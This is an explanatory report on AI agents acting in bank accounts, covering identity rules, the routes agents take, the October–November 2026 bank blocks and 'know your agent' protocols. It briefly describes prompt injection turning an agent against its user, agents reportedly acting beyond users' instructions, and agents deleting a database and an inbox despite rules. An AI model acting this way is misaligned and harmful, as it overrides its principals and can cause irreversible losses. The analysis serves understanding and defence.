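# AI agents as bank customers: what banks can detect and control

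## How a bank identifies its customers and how AI agents reach accounts

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as logging in to a website or sending a payment, with little step-by-step direction. People have begun to use agents to read balances, pay bills, move savings to a better rate, and fill in applications for new accounts. Many of these are outside agents, meaning that they come from technology companies rather than the customer's bank. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for.

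Banks often cannot tell who or what is acting in an account. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech in Milan in November 2026 that large banks were already encountering agents that tried to act in customers' accounts. He added that the banks could not check whether such an agent was genuine or whether the account holder had consented, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Barr named no banks and gave no count of incidents, so his speech is evidence of the problem but not of its size. Several large US banks had blocked outside agents by the time he spoke.

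There are three main views on what a bank should do about AI agents. Some people would keep outside agents out of accounts. Others would admit agents that identify themselves through a channel the bank controls. A third group would let customers choose their agents and set rules for who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether a bank can tell software from a person, whether it can tell what the customer approved, whether identity checks can keep out an AI system that no person answers for, and what anyone can still control once payments bypass banks. The answers depend on what a bank checks and what information it receives when an agent tries to use an account.

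### Account opening, login and monitoring

Know your customer (KYC) is a financial institution's duty to establish who its customer is and keep that information current. In practice, a bank checks a customer when the account opens, when someone logs in, and when money moves.

In the United States, the Customer Identification Program rule governs how banks identify customers who open accounts. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number (for a US person, a taxpayer number) and, for an individual, a date of birth. It must verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening the account, using documents such as a passport or driver's licence, other methods such as comparing the details with a credit bureau's records, or both. Under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the bank must be able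 to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", which is well short of proof. Each bank fits its procedures to its size, customers and risks. The procedures must also cover cases where the bank cannot verify a customer's identity, including when to refuse an account, what the customer may do while checks continue, when to close the account, and when to report suspicious activity to the authorities.

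The rule does not require customers to appear in person, so a bank can identify them from a form and some images. It also does not require the bank to check who or what fills in the form. The rule applies when someone opens an account, not at each login, because a "customer" is a person that opens a new account in the regulatory definition that BankersOnline reproduces. The definition excludes people who already have an account, as long as the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are.

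Banks must take a further step with companies, because a company's papers do not reveal who is behind it. Before the Customer Due Diligence rule, banks had no general duty to find out. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, argued in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) that this gap let criminals use the financial system anonymously. The rule has two tests, which are set out in full in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*. Under the ownership test, the bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company. Under the control test, it must identify one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as a chief executive. Anyone who meets either test is a beneficial owner, and a company can have between one and five of them.

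Banks add together a person's indirect stakes in a customer. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), Betty holds 20 percent of a customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another. Her total of 36⅔ percent makes her a beneficial owner. Carl and Diane hold 16⅔ percent each, so the bank need not record either of them. If five partners owned 20 percent each, nobody would meet the ownership test, and the bank would record only the one person in control. The control test therefore guarantees that the bank records at least one person for every customer the rule covers, which excludes some customers, such as listed companies.

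The bank gets the beneficial owner's name from whoever opens the account for the company, and that individual certifies it to the best of their knowledge. The bank must verify that the named owner is a real person with that name and date of birth, but it need not investigate whether that person really owns the shares. FinCEN explains that the bank may rely on what the company's representative presents unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. Since February 2026, banks may also skip identifying and verifying the owners when an existing corporate customer opens another account, provided no such doubts have arisen and the bank's own risk procedures do not require it. A November 2026 proposal would make that relief permanent and would not directly affect the Customer Identification Program, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence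 Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Internationally, Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also calls on countries to make banks identify customers and their beneficial owners.

At login, the bank asks whoever is connecting for something that only the customer should have, rather than establishing identity afresh. FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2024), joint guidance from the US bank regulators, distinguishes three factors: something you know (a password), something you have (a phone that receives codes) and something you are (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication combines at least two. The regulators consider a single factor inadequate for high-risk transactions, even with other safeguards. They consider large or irrevocable payments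 riskier. They also warn that a hacker can intercept a one-time code on its way to the customer.

These defences are designed for cases where the customer wants to keep the intruder out. An agent can pass both factors if the customer willingly gives it the password and then passes on the code.

The last check continues for as long as the account is open. Under the due diligence rule, a bank must understand what a customer relationship is for and monitor transactions to identify and report suspicious ones. Identifying the customer at opening does not satisfy these duties, as the regulators note in FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance Customer Identification*. Monitoring relies heavily on what is normal for people, so an honest agent's activity may look abnormal. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, imagines a customer whose agent checks her balance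 every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. This is not criminal, but Gorelov expects such continuous transfers to cause errors in systems that look for departures from human habits. Christopher Waller, another Federal Reserve governor, similarly said in September 2026 that fraud detection may need recalibrating for the way agents pay, as The Tribune's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026) reports.

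### The routes an agent can take

IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that in many of the cases that came to light in October 2026, customers had given an agent their login details. This is credential sharing. For example, the agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can operate a browser on a remote machine. In the version that OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes, it pauses at a login page and the user takes over the browser to sign in. A later version, which Notebookcheck covered in August 2026, shows the user a form for the username, the password and, if the site requires one, a two-factor code. The details go straight to the remote browser, and the agent continues. An agent can also work inside the customer's own browser, on sites where the customer has already logged in. OpenAI's browser Atlas allows this, but on financial sites the agent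 pauses to make sure that the customer is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

Either way, the bank receives a valid login followed by a series of clicks and page requests. These come from an unfamiliar machine if the agent uses a remote browser, and from the customer's usual computer if it uses a browser like Atlas. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) says such an agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, and calls it indistinguishable from the customer to the bank's systems. "Indistinguishable" is probably too strong, since a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.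 However, the source would have little way of knowing about sessions that went undetected.

Open banking gives the bank much more information about who is connecting. With the customer's authorisation, an outside service reaches account data, and sometimes payments, through an interface the bank provides. The bank can name the company making the request and can narrow or withdraw its permission, and the agent does not need the customer's password. Large US banks that refuse agent logins still allow read-only access this way, so an outside service can see account information but cannot move money or change settings. Charles Schwab, a US brokerage and bank, is building a similar connection for AI tools using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside systems. IBTimes UK points out that Schwab's own permissions, rather than the protocol, would make the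 connection read-only.

US banks share data through such interfaces voluntarily for now. The federal open banking rule of October 2024 would require them to do so for free, but a court has stopped its enforcement and the regulator is reconsidering it.

An agent that shops may never use the bank's website. It can pay with a card number or with a payment token, a substitute number that stands in for the card. The merchant then sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, with the amount and the merchant's name. The bank ordinarily can't tell from the request whether a person or a program chose the goods. According to Waller, the card networks are addressing this by developing ways to register agents and to record what customers have approved.

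Some agents have telephoned bank call centres, according to an October 2026 report by Axios, a US news outlet, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. On such a call, the bank receives a voice and some answers to security questions. Regulators had already identified call centres as a weak point before agents could hold a conversation.

An agent can also help to open the account. The bank then receives much the same application as it would from anyone applying online, with the required personal details and perhaps a picture of a passport. If the details are true and the applicant is real, the agent has only filled in the form for them. When a company applies, an individual must still certify who its beneficial owners are, but a bank that receives only an online form cannot directly see who completed it.

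The remaining route avoids banks by using a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet whose user, which can be an agent, holds the keys without an institution in between. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that control the private keys directly or have delegated authority to sign. It also describes x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started. The agent requests something from a server, such as a data feed, and the server replies with the web's standard code for "payment required" and machine-readable instructions for paying. The agent then pays and repeats the request without needing a person's approval. These payments often use a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A bank receives no information about the payment unless the money starts or ends in a bank account, and even then it may see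 only a transfer to or from an exchange.

### Four kinds of agent and three separate questions

A bank cannot tell from the route an agent takes what sort of agent it is. A *declared agent* works for a customer and identifies itself to the bank. Few agents can do this yet in a form that banks recognise. Meta, whose assistant Muse was among those the banks blocked, is developing a signal for this purpose. An *undeclared agent* also works for a customer but presents itself as the customer, usually because it can only get in with the customer's password. A *criminal's agent* uses a stolen or false identity, and may pose as a person or as somebody's legitimate agent.

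An *unsupervised agent* is one that no person is watching. Mao and colleagues grade financial agents by autonomy, from those that only give advice to those that run a whole portfolio with no human review of individual transactions. Humans set the goals even for the most autonomous agents on this scale. An unsupervised agent is at the top of the scale or just beyond it, and whoever set its goals has stopped paying attention or cannot be found.

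The bank may not know which of these categories an agent belongs to. An undeclared agent and a criminal's agent can send it the same password from the same kind of remote machine. An agent's declaration also doesn't guarantee its conduct. A declared agent can be manipulated by prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. The agent would then act for a thief while truthfully naming its principal.

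A bank has to establish whether it is dealing with software, whose software it is, and whether the customer approved the action. For most of the history of online banking, one login stood in for all three checks, since the person who knew the password was normally the customer, doing what the customer wanted. When an agent logs in, the bank has to check each separately. Barr's complaint covers the second and third, the agent's authenticity and the customer's consent. Waller made a similar distinction for payments, where a bank would need to know both that the buyer may pay and that the agent has authority to pay on the buyer's behalf. Wagner and Mushahwar add, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, that even if the customer did authorise something, it may be hard to prove afterwards what it was.

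Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, expects bill payment to be among the first common uses of AI agents that make payments (Lukka 2026, *BFSI Summit*). Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay this month's electricity bill of $140. She gives it her password and the code that her bank texts to her. The agent logs in, adds the electricity company as a new payee and sends the money. The bank records a correct password, a valid code, a new payee and a payment of $140.

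Other events could have left nearly the same records. She might have done it all by hand. Her agent might have found a forged bill in her email and paid a fraudster under the electricity company's name. Or a thief's agent might have used a password and code she had typed into a fake copy of the bank's website.

The bank cannot tell from a correct password whether a person or a program entered it, because both enter the same characters. It also cannot tell whose software entered it, since her agent and the thief's both had the password. Nor can it tell whether she approved the payment, because it checked the password before the payee and the amount were specified. A second code at the moment of payment would help if it went to her and not to the agent, and if the message named the payee and the amount. In the case of the forged bill, she would still have to notice that the account number was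 wrong.

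## The case for blocking outside agents

A bank that cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief's can refuse both. Several large banks did so in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can shop and pay bills for its user. People have since downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*

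### What the banks blocked

JPMorgan Chase was the first to act against outside agents. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of rogue agents on an earnings call on 13 October and said "there could be thousands of them". A spokeswoman said the bank's policy is not to let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them. Customers can still give agents read-only access through open banking providers such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, according to National Law Review. JPMorgan has given no date for allowing agents to do more.

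Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The bank wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, and it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved. Later that month, it asked customers not to give their passwords to anyone, including AI tools that offer to act for them, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*. Authorised services can still read balances.

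Citigroup and Charles Schwab stated their positions on 16 October. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to a customer's account or transact directly on its digital platforms, but customers can give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access. Schwab blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse, while it builds its own read-only connection for AI tools.

Morgan Stanley's block came to light on 22 October. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said that the bank had begun to keep outside agents off its platforms. Mills does not say what Morgan Stanley still permits, but reports that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it. Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to put the risk on customers who use agents but did not ban agents outright, although some accounts list it among the banks that block them.

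Several large Canadian banks, including RBC and TD, announced blocks on personal AI agents in late October, according to MoneySense's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). In Britain, HSBC, Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest and Nationwide followed in early November. Their restrictions vary, and some prohibit transactions that the account holder has not directly approved, according to a Turkish news report, *HSBC dahil 5 dev bankadan kritik karar! Yapay zekaya hesap erişimi yasaklandı*. People close to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority say the regulator is leaving the decision to the banks for now, according to DonanımHaber's *İngiltere'nin en büyük bankaları AI ajanlarını yasakladı*.

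### What the banks had seen

Mills's sources said banks were finding outside agents operating in customer accounts, usually with login details the customers had supplied. Besides the agents that contacted call centres, the sources described some that had tried to take actions apparently independent of the user's instructions.

That last claim is the most alarming and the hardest to assess. The same sources told Mills that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. A bank that doesn't know what the customer asked for will struggle to show that the agent did something else. It might find out from a customer's complaint, but Mills describes no such case. Mills wrote only that agents appeared to act without customers' permission, but some later reports dropped that qualification. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*, for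 example, says that they did act without permission.

Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but it may still have seen ordinary agents sent by customers. The word "rogue" is ambiguous, since bankers seem to use it both for an agent that exceeds its instructions and for one that gets into an account without permission. Will Chalmers, the finance director of Lloyds, said that his bank had found no sign of any agents in customer accounts, so its restrictions are precautionary.

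Schwab is the only one of these banks to have said how many attempts it blocks. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was blocking attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK. National Law Review reports the figure as 10 to 20 a week, and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports it as dozens. Wurster called it "not many" and thought this was because people are not using agents this way in their financial lives. The count excludes any agents that Schwab failed to recognise.

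Gulf News notes that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity that Axios and Reuters described. According to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks argued that most of it was customers sharing their credentials and was "in no way" a cyberattack. On the public evidence he seems to be right. Customers had sent most of the agents that were entering accounts, though the number of agents is unknown. Since nobody has shown that they did much harm, the case for blocking them has to rest on the harm they could do.

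### The security argument

An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all her permissions. Even if she has told it only to check her balance, it can add a payee, change her contact details or send her savings abroad. The bank cannot see or enforce her instruction, so the safety of the account depends on software from a company that may have no agreement with the bank.

Agents sometimes break such instructions with no attacker involved. The Blaze describes two cases from outside banking. An agent from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, deleted a company's database despite rules against destructive actions. Another agent, OpenClaw, deleted the entire inbox of a safety researcher at Meta who had asked it to manage her email. A bank might be able to restore a deleted record, but a payment can be harder to recover. Danny Lohrfink of the financial planning company Wealth.com says in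 The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer." An agent can also make many transfers while its user is asleep.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, is more worried about deliberate attacks. In a November 2026 post quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, it argued that risk management for agents is not yet "sufficiently developed" to give them access to financial accounts. Its main example is prompt injection, which could let a fraudster empty a customer's account without stealing a password or deceiving the customer. The institute acknowledges that developers train their models to resist such attacks, but calls the results "not nearly good enough."

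The strength of this argument depends on how often such attacks succeed and how much money the agent can reach when one does. A bank has little influence over the success rate because it does not build the agent. It could cap the amount within reach, but only if it could tell the agent's payments from the customer's own. When the agent uses the customer's password, any cap on the agent also applies to the customer.

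The banks' remaining complaint is that they cannot assign responsibility when money goes to the wrong person. The customer may have asked for the payment and regretted it, the agent may have misread her request, a fraudster may have deceived the agent, or the developer may have built the agent badly. The bank's records show a valid login in every case. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* reports that the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association sent a joint letter asking for technical guides to help banks establish which automated system is acting, what it may do and what records exist.

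The law also does not yet settle who should be responsible when a rogue agent makes an unauthorised transfer. Senator Ruben Gallego raised the question at a Senate hearing with Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post. She called it timely but declined to take a position, FedScoop reports. According to The Paypers, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law may need clarifying.

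A complete ban also makes the bank's job easier, because it only has to decide whether a session is automated, which is already difficult. If it admitted some agents that use passwords, it would also have to judge whether each automated session serves the customer or a thief. But under a ban, customers with legitimate agents lose a service they wanted, and the bank may lock some of them out of their accounts after mistaking their agent's payment for fraud.

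Most of this is a good argument against sharing passwords, but a weaker one against giving agents any power to pay. For example, a bank could issue an agent its own credential, valid only for payments to existing payees and up to $200 a month. A fraudster might still deceive the agent but could not empty the account, and the bank could tell from its records which payments the agent had made. The Bank Policy Institute's position would rule out this arrangement too, at least for now. To justify that, the institute would need to show that the remaining risk is too high, or that banks cannot yet make the limits work.

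### Deposit flight and bank runs

Some of the banks' concern is about agents that work exactly as their users intend. The average US checking account pays about 0.1 percent a year, while alternatives pay between 3.3 and 5 percent, according to a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, which The Paypers summarises. For a customer with $10,000, the difference at the lower of those rates is:

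- at 0.1 percent: $10,000 × 0.001 = $10 a year
- at 3.3 percent: $10,000 × 0.033 = $330 a year

The customer gains $320 a year by moving the money. Many people don't bother, because they would have to compare accounts, open one and keep enough in the old account for their bills. An agent could do all of this after a single instruction, though it would need some judgement to do it well. Realtid's *AI kan ge bankkunden makt över sparräntan* points out that the highest rate is not always the best offer once an agent has weighed deposit insurance, fees and withdrawal limits.

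Banks profit when customers neglect their money. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes banks' margin as the gap between what customers could do with their money and what they actually do. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Apollo's economist calculates that paying 3 percent on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. This is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because it applies the higher rate to every dollar, including money that people need for next week's rent.

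Losing cheap deposits slowly would hurt a bank's profits, but losing them all at once could destroy the bank, because it has lent out most of the money and cannot get it back quickly. Barr raised this danger in his Milan speech. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An agent could notice a better rate or a sign of trouble at the bank and move the money immediately. Infobae reports Barr as saying that if many customers used similar agents, bank runs could unfold within minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* shows that his warning included legitimate agents.

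Better rates elsewhere would probably affect withdrawals quite differently from signs that a bank is in trouble. An agent looking for a better rate has no need to hurry, since waiting a week costs its user about $6 on a balance of $10,000. A bank could therefore delay such transfers by several days at little cost to savers. But a depositor who expects the bank to fail wants to withdraw before everyone else does. Deposit insurance covers ordinary household balances in the United States, which should remove most of the reason to panic. However, an agent's developer may not have designed it to consider insurance, and large business deposits often exceed the limit. Agents built on the same model might also interpret a rumour the same way and all act on it at once.

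Experts who spoke to the trade newspaper American Banker consider such a run possible but unlikely. Technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it hard for Muse or any other agent to move everyone's deposits soon, according to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). Schwab's small number of blocked attempts fits this view, as does an episode from the 1970s and 1980s, when the brokerage Merrill Lynch offered market rates that US banks could not legally match. Its Cash Management Account drew more than $200 billion in cheap deposits out of banks, but this took up to five years, according to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* Banks largely ended the threat once Congress let them offer market rates too.

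The reply is convincing about the near future, when few people will have given an agent control of their savings. It is less convincing about the longer term, because agents would remove the inertia it relies on. A customer has to overcome that inertia only once, when she sets up the agent. Banks also maintain some of the technical hurdles themselves, so the reply cannot fully reassure a bank that is deciding whether to remove them.

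Even so, the danger of runs doesn't make a strong case for a complete block. Barr asked for strict authentication, explicit proof of consent for each action, technical limits on what agents can do, and rules requiring them to respect norms, but he did not call for a complete block. Requiring the customer's consent to each transfer would bring back much of the delay that agents remove. A block would also leave part of the problem in place, because an agent with read-only access could warn a million users about the same bank in the same minute, and they could then move the money themselves.

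### Customer protection and commercial motives

Blocking outside agents also protects the banks' income. Lohrfink, who favours human approval for transfers, says that letting agents search for the best return is "not good business for banks", because the effort of moving money leads customers to leave it in cash, which banks can lend at higher rates. McKinsey estimates that if British customers moved even 5 to 10 percent of bank deposits to better-paying products, banks' profits from deposits could fall by a fifth or more.

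Banks' own statements and products support the suspicion. According to The Paypers, US lenders told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yield products, a concern about funding rather than theft. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own automatic cash sweep, Smart Cash, and that Schwab is rolling out an assistant called Charley. Wurster said that Schwab blocks outside agents because it wants "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security matter, but controlling the experience is at least partly about keeping the customer's attention.

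A commercial motive for blocking agents would not make the security argument wrong. Sharing a password with an agent would be just as dangerous at a bank that paid 5 percent interest on every account. But a banker with 40 years' experience writes in Gulf News' *Could AI help customers earn more from their bank cash?* that protecting customers and protecting cheap funding are "different objectives", and that banks should be honest about the distinction. The way to tell which objective a measure serves is to ask whether a bank with no cheap deposits to lose would have taken it.

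Such a bank would still refuse agents that log in with a customer's password, and it would still tell customers not to share their passwords. Security concerns fully explain these measures, which make up most of what banks did in October and November.

It would probably also allow read-only access, although an agent that can read an account can leak what it finds there. Allowing this access somewhat weakens the charge of commercial motive, because a bank that cared only about its deposits would have reason to block it. An agent that can see $10,000 in a checking account can tell its owner that she is giving up $320 a year.

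Requiring human approval for outgoing money gives the customer a chance to notice a payment she never wanted. It also preserves some of the inconvenience that discourages customers from moving their savings. Moynihan's version would apply to any money leaving an account. Security alone could justify requiring approval for a new payee or a large sum, but hardly for the same electricity bill every month.

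Security only partly explains why a bank would ban outside agents and promote its own. A bank can identify its own assistant, limit what it does and keep a full record of its actions. But fraudsters can try to deceive that assistant too, and owning it doesn't guarantee that they will fail. If the bank's automated sweep moved money only among its own products, the ban would also serve a commercial purpose, because customers would have no automated way to find a better rate elsewhere.

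National Law Review notes that if the reconsidered US open banking rule lets banks charge reasonable fees for account data, they will have an economic incentive to admit agents through their own interfaces. If a bank dropped its security objections as soon as it could charge, with no change in the agents or the safeguards, it would be hard to believe that security was its real reason for blocking them.

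We should learn more about banks' motives from the order in which they eventually open up payments to agents. A thief can steal money by sending it to a new payee, but gains little from moving it to the customer's existing account at another bank, unless the thief controls that account too. A bank worried mainly about theft would therefore let agents move savings between a customer's own accounts, including those at other banks, before it let them pay strangers. If a bank lets agents pay new companies but still stops them from moving savings to the customer's own account elsewhere, security will not explain the difference.

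## The case for admitting agents that identify themselves

A bank that gives an agent its own credential can limit the agent or shut it out without affecting the customer's own access. People who favour this approach accept most of what the banks say about shared passwords, but their remedy is for agents to identify themselves and for the bank to check each one and decide what it may do.

### Who holds this view

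Three weeks before JPMorgan spoke out against outside agents, six banks published a version of the case for admitting agents that identify themselves. ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest released joint principles for "agentic commerce", in which an AI agent makes a purchase or helps with one, on 22 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The first principle, which Loosemore quotes in full in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* (2026), is that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an agent is taking part and whom it is acting for.

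The banks also want customers to control what an agent may do, and want auditable records of what each customer asked for. They think liability should reflect where the risk or mistake arose. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The group intends to publish a second paper on how to apply them, The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports. The group will also discuss with policymakers the compulsory disclosure of agents, according to The Standard's *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*.

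Two of the six, Bank of America and NatWest, restricted agents within weeks of signing the principles. The conflict is limited, because the principles cover payments to merchants, while the restrictions mainly cover agents that enter bank accounts. But the principles also list limits on agents' access to platforms as a danger to customer choice. A bank that objects when a shop turns agents away needs to explain why its own refusal is different. It could point to the greater harm an agent can do inside a bank account, though that supports stricter limits at least as much as refusal.

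The card networks argue most firmly for admitting agents that identify themselves. Visa's *Security and Trust* tells merchants that blocking malicious bots protects their business, but that they lose a sale when they block an authorised agent. Visa and Mastercard earn money from card payments, so they have an interest in agents that pay by card. Consumer reluctance is a problem for them, as Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent & control* reports that only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

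Waller's position is more conditional. He seems to favour admitting agents once the necessary checks exist, and he doesn't think they exist yet. In his September speech at the Sibos banking conference in Miami, he separated agents that help a buyer search from agents that make the purchase on the buyer's behalf. He thought such delegation would suit businesses well, because their purchases often recur and already follow rules such as approved suppliers and budget limits. But the industry would first need standards for how agents "carry identity, consent, and payment credentials across the full ecommerce stack", as *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) quotes him. In November he still said that finance was a long way from being able to rely on agents for transactions, according to Reuters' *Waller, de la Fed*.

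### Know your agent

The usual name for these checks is "know your agent" (KYA), by analogy with KYC. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, expects agent payments to require a move from one to the other. No regulator has defined KYA, and companies that sell identity products use the term loosely. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and large businesses, sets out what an organisation would have to know about each request. Applied to a bank, it comes to five things:

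- *Identity* is which company runs the agent, and which particular agent is asking.
- *Capability* is what the bank lets that kind of agent do at all, such as reading balances or paying existing payees.
- *Authority* is what this customer has allowed this agent to do, which may be much less.
- *Monitoring* is keeping a record of what the agent does and comparing it with what the customer allowed.
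- *Recourse* is how the customer can stop the agent, dispute a payment and get it reversed.

Capability and authority are easy to confuse. A bank might allow a certain company's agents to pay bills, but if a customer has told her agent only to watch her balance, it still has no authority to pay her bills.

KYA would supplement KYC. The bank would still have to establish who the customer is, and the agent would act under that customer's name. KYA might not need new law. *Agentic AI in payments* (2026), by GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate responsibility for what an agent does. GLEIF thinks the missing piece is a practical way to show that someone delegated authority to the agent. If so, better records would answer much of the banks' complaint that they cannot work out who is responsible for a bad payment.

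### How an agent proves who it is

The proof starts with a *key pair*, two linked numbers that the company running the agent generates. The company keeps one number, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Software that holds the private key can attach a signature to a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

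Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, applies this to ordinary web traffic. When the agent requests a page, its software signs the website's address, the time of signing and an expiry time, and adds a pointer to the public key. The bank's server fetches the key and checks the signature. Websites have traditionally relied on the name a program gives for itself, which any other program can copy. A fraudster cannot reuse a signature as freely, because it works only for that website and for a short time. For a payment, the bank would want the signature to cover the payee and the amount too, so that nobody could change them on the way.

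A valid signature shows only that the sender has the private key. A fraudster can generate a key pair in a second and sign everything correctly. The bank therefore needs a *registry*, a list of public keys with the company behind each one and some assurance that someone has checked the company. Each bank could keep its own list, but then thousands of banks would be checking the same few companies, and a small developer might never manage to register with all of them. A shared registry avoids this, but it gives whoever runs it the power to decide which agents can do business.

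So far, the bank knows whose software it is dealing with but not which customer the agent works for, since a company like Meta would sign for millions of users. The bank can find out through OAuth, a standard for connecting one service to another without sharing a password. The agent sends the customer to the bank's own login page, where she signs in and sees what the agent is asking for. If she agrees, the bank gives the agent an *access token*, a string of characters that stands for her permission. Open banking connections commonly work this way already.

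OAuth permissions are usually broad, such as "read transactions" or "make payments". A *mandate* is a narrower, digitally signed record of what the customer has allowed, with limits such as the payee, amount and expiry date. She might sign it by using her fingerprint to unlock a key stored on her phone. If the agent changed the limit from $150 to $1,500, her signature would no longer match the mandate. The mandate can therefore serve as evidence in a dispute as well as an instruction to the bank.

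The bank also needs a way to withdraw each of these permissions separately. The customer can cancel one mandate and keep the others. If an agent starts to behave strangely, the bank can cancel its token, which ends its access to that account. If attackers find a way to hijack all the agents from one company, the registry can suspend the company's key. Banks can't be this precise with agents that use passwords, because they would have to find them one session at a time or lock the customers out.

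### What the protocols supply

Companies have built most of these parts, but separately. Participants at a June 2026 meeting heard that four major standards for agent payments had appeared within a year, each at a different layer, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). One of them, x402, mainly serves cryptocurrency payments. None of the five protocols most relevant to a bank covers the whole chain from the key pair to revocation.

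Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, supplies the signed request. A merchant can use the signature to check that an agent is genuine, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*. This helps the merchant tell a customer's agent from a scraper or a thief. Because the merchant does the check, the bank that issued the card benefits only if the result reaches it with the payment request. The protocol doesn't give an agent access to a bank account.

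Mastercard's Agent Pay ties an agent to an individual cardholder using the same card tokens that already protect payments by phone. A bank can recognise a payment made with such a token as an agent's, and can in principle cancel the token without replacing the customer's card. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments* (2025), Agent Pay also uses passkeys, which replace passwords with a key on the customer's device. Agent Pay covers only payments that run through Mastercard, so it doesn't cover, for example, a bank transfer to an electricity company.

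Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is presented by its designers as an open extension to existing agent standards. It supplies three kinds of mandates, according to Google Cloud slides in Worldline's *AI in payments innovation*. A cart mandate covers a particular purchase that the customer is present to approve. An intent mandate covers purchases made in the customer's absence, under conditions the customer set in advance. A payment mandate gives the payment network and the bank information about the agent's role. AP2 is the closest of the five to what a bank needs for delegated payments, but a mandate has no effect unless the bank receives it and enforces its limits. The bank must also decide whether it trusts the agent's developer. A later project, Verifiable Intent, combines AP2 with Mastercard's Agent Pay, and its partners include the payment processors Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay,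 according to Trusted Agents' *The Agentic Shift*.

KYAPay, from the start-up Skyfire, puts information about an agent and the person behind it into a signed token, which can also carry the means to pay. A service that has never dealt with the agent can use the token to decide whether to admit the agent, which makes KYAPay useful for one-off purchases from unfamiliar sellers. A bank would gain less because it already knows its customers, and it would have to trust whoever vouched for the details in the token.

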